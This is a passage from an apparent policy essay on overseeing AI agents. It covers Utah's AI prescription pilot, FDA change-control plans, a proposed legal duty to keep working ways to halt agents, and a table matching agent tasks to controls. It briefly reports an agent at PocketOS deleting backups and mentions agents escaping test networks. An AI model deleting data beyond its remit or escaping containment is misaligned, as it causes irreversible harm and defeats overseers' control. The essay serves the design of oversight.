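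If the AI makes a mistake, the patient bears any physical harm but keeps the right to sue. The company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who could take the blame for a decision they took no part in. The state can cap its own penalties and give a company time, such as 30 days, to fix a breach. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. At that price, it would be hard to pay physicians to approve every prescription, so the company has a strong reason to want lighter review.

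Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the first pilot from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 11 of them asked the state to halt it. The state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

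An agent that passes such a test may fail it after an update. US law lets makers of medical AI deal with this in advance through a predetermined change control plan, an option Congress added in December 2022. The company submits the plan when it asks the FDA for permission to sell a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for making and testing them, and assess the changes' benefits and risks.

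Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95 percent of tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company needs no further approval to release a version that passes this test. It can't release a version that fails, and it would need to submit a new application before using the software to detect a different disease.

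The FDA therefore decides, before any patient is affected, what may change in the software. It does not review each update or monitor the software in use, so the doctor reading the scan has to catch individual errors. The usual duties to report injuries and recall faulty devices apply afterwards. If a bad update passes its tests, patients bear the harm and have to seek compensation from the company or the hospital.

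No study seems to have examined whether devices with such plans are safer or improve faster than others. Lee and colleagues found that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This gives some support to testing, but does not show that a company's own tests of later updates are good enough. The system's clearest advantage is speed, because a company can release a planned repair without waiting for the regulator.

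The same approach could let an agent's provider replace the underlying model if the new version passes agreed tests. The plan could also state which results would require the provider to restore the previous version, to avoid arguments during an incident. The approach would work poorly for an agent that changes through its own memory, because there is no release to test. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents do not currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways their providers cannot trace. Providers of such agents might have to reset the memory regularly or test each copy at fixed intervals.

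### A duty to be able to stop

Perez's reform would cover agents that run across several companies' computers, which neither Utah's pilot nor the FDA's system deals with. It would legally require whoever controls each point at which an agent can be halted to maintain a working way to halt it. Before release, all these companies would agree to a binding interruption plan. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to sign agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access, but it doesn't specify what they owe each other when a system must stop.

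While harm is imminent or under way, the supervising agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. Perez would require each order to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Each order would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The agent should have no part in deciding whether an order is valid.

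Stopping an agent requires evidence, and the provider holds most of it. Perez would therefore give deployers access to the provider's testing records and have them report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge the provider's findings. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access, but they did so by contract, not because the law required it.

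The remaining proposals assume that some stops will fail:

- Equipment that an agent controls would have a manual stop that anyone present could use.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI.
- Some actions, such as transfers and deletions, would take effect only after a delay.
- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them.

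The last two would have helped PocketOS most, because its agent deleted the backups too and finished long before any agency could have issued an order. Emergency orders suit harm that lasts for hours or days.

The companies at each point of control would pay for maintaining and testing the stops. If an agency stops a harmless agent by mistake, the agent's users lose the service, and Perez proposes a prompt review for those affected but no compensation. That could make agencies too willing to stop agents, since others would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

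No country has adopted this system, so the evidence for it is indirect. Perez's incident data show that stopping mechanisms are often missing, which is a reason to build them but doesn't prove they would work. The Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, shows how hard coordination can be. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

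The closest American bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill covers only the companies that operate the technology, allows an order only after an incident, and sets no conditions for restarting. Perez does not set a maximum halt time. Adding one and testing it with drills would let an authority find out before an emergency whether the companies can stop an agent together.

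### Matching controls to tasks

The right combination depends on how quickly an agent can do harm, whether anyone can undo it and who would notice. If the harm would be fast and permanent, limits need to apply before the action takes effect. Detecting slow harm that nobody can see in a single case requires comparing many cases, with a rule fixed in advance for when to suspend the agent. People are most useful where they can see what has gone wrong and have time to judge. The table applies this to common tasks. Its entries are judgements, and an agent that does several tasks would need the controls for each.

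| Agent's task | Speed of harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices? | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Slow, if a person reads the result first | Usually | The user, if they check | Logs, complaints and ordinary updates |
| Changing a company's database | Seconds | Yes, with a delay or a separate backup | The company, often quickly | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion, backups the agent cannot reach |
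| Making payments | Under a second | Sometimes | The payer or recipient | Spending caps, a hold on unusual payments, a tested halt for all copies |
| Ranking job applicants | Builds up over weeks | Rarely | Almost nobody, from one case | Tests before each update, comparisons between groups, suspension at a fixed threshold |
| Prescribing low-risk creams | Hours to days | Usually, if the patient stops | The patient or a physician | A fixed list of drugs, staged review, return to full approval after a severe event |
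| Sending confidential files | Under a second | No | Often nobody | No access by default, approval of each disclosure |
| Driving a car | Under a second | Not if someone is hurt | Passengers and bystanders | Automatic safe responses, permits, near-miss reports, power to halt the fleet |
| Testing hacking skills before release | Minutes to days | Partly | The developer, then the victim | An isolated network, monitoring by default, automatic halt if the agent gets out |
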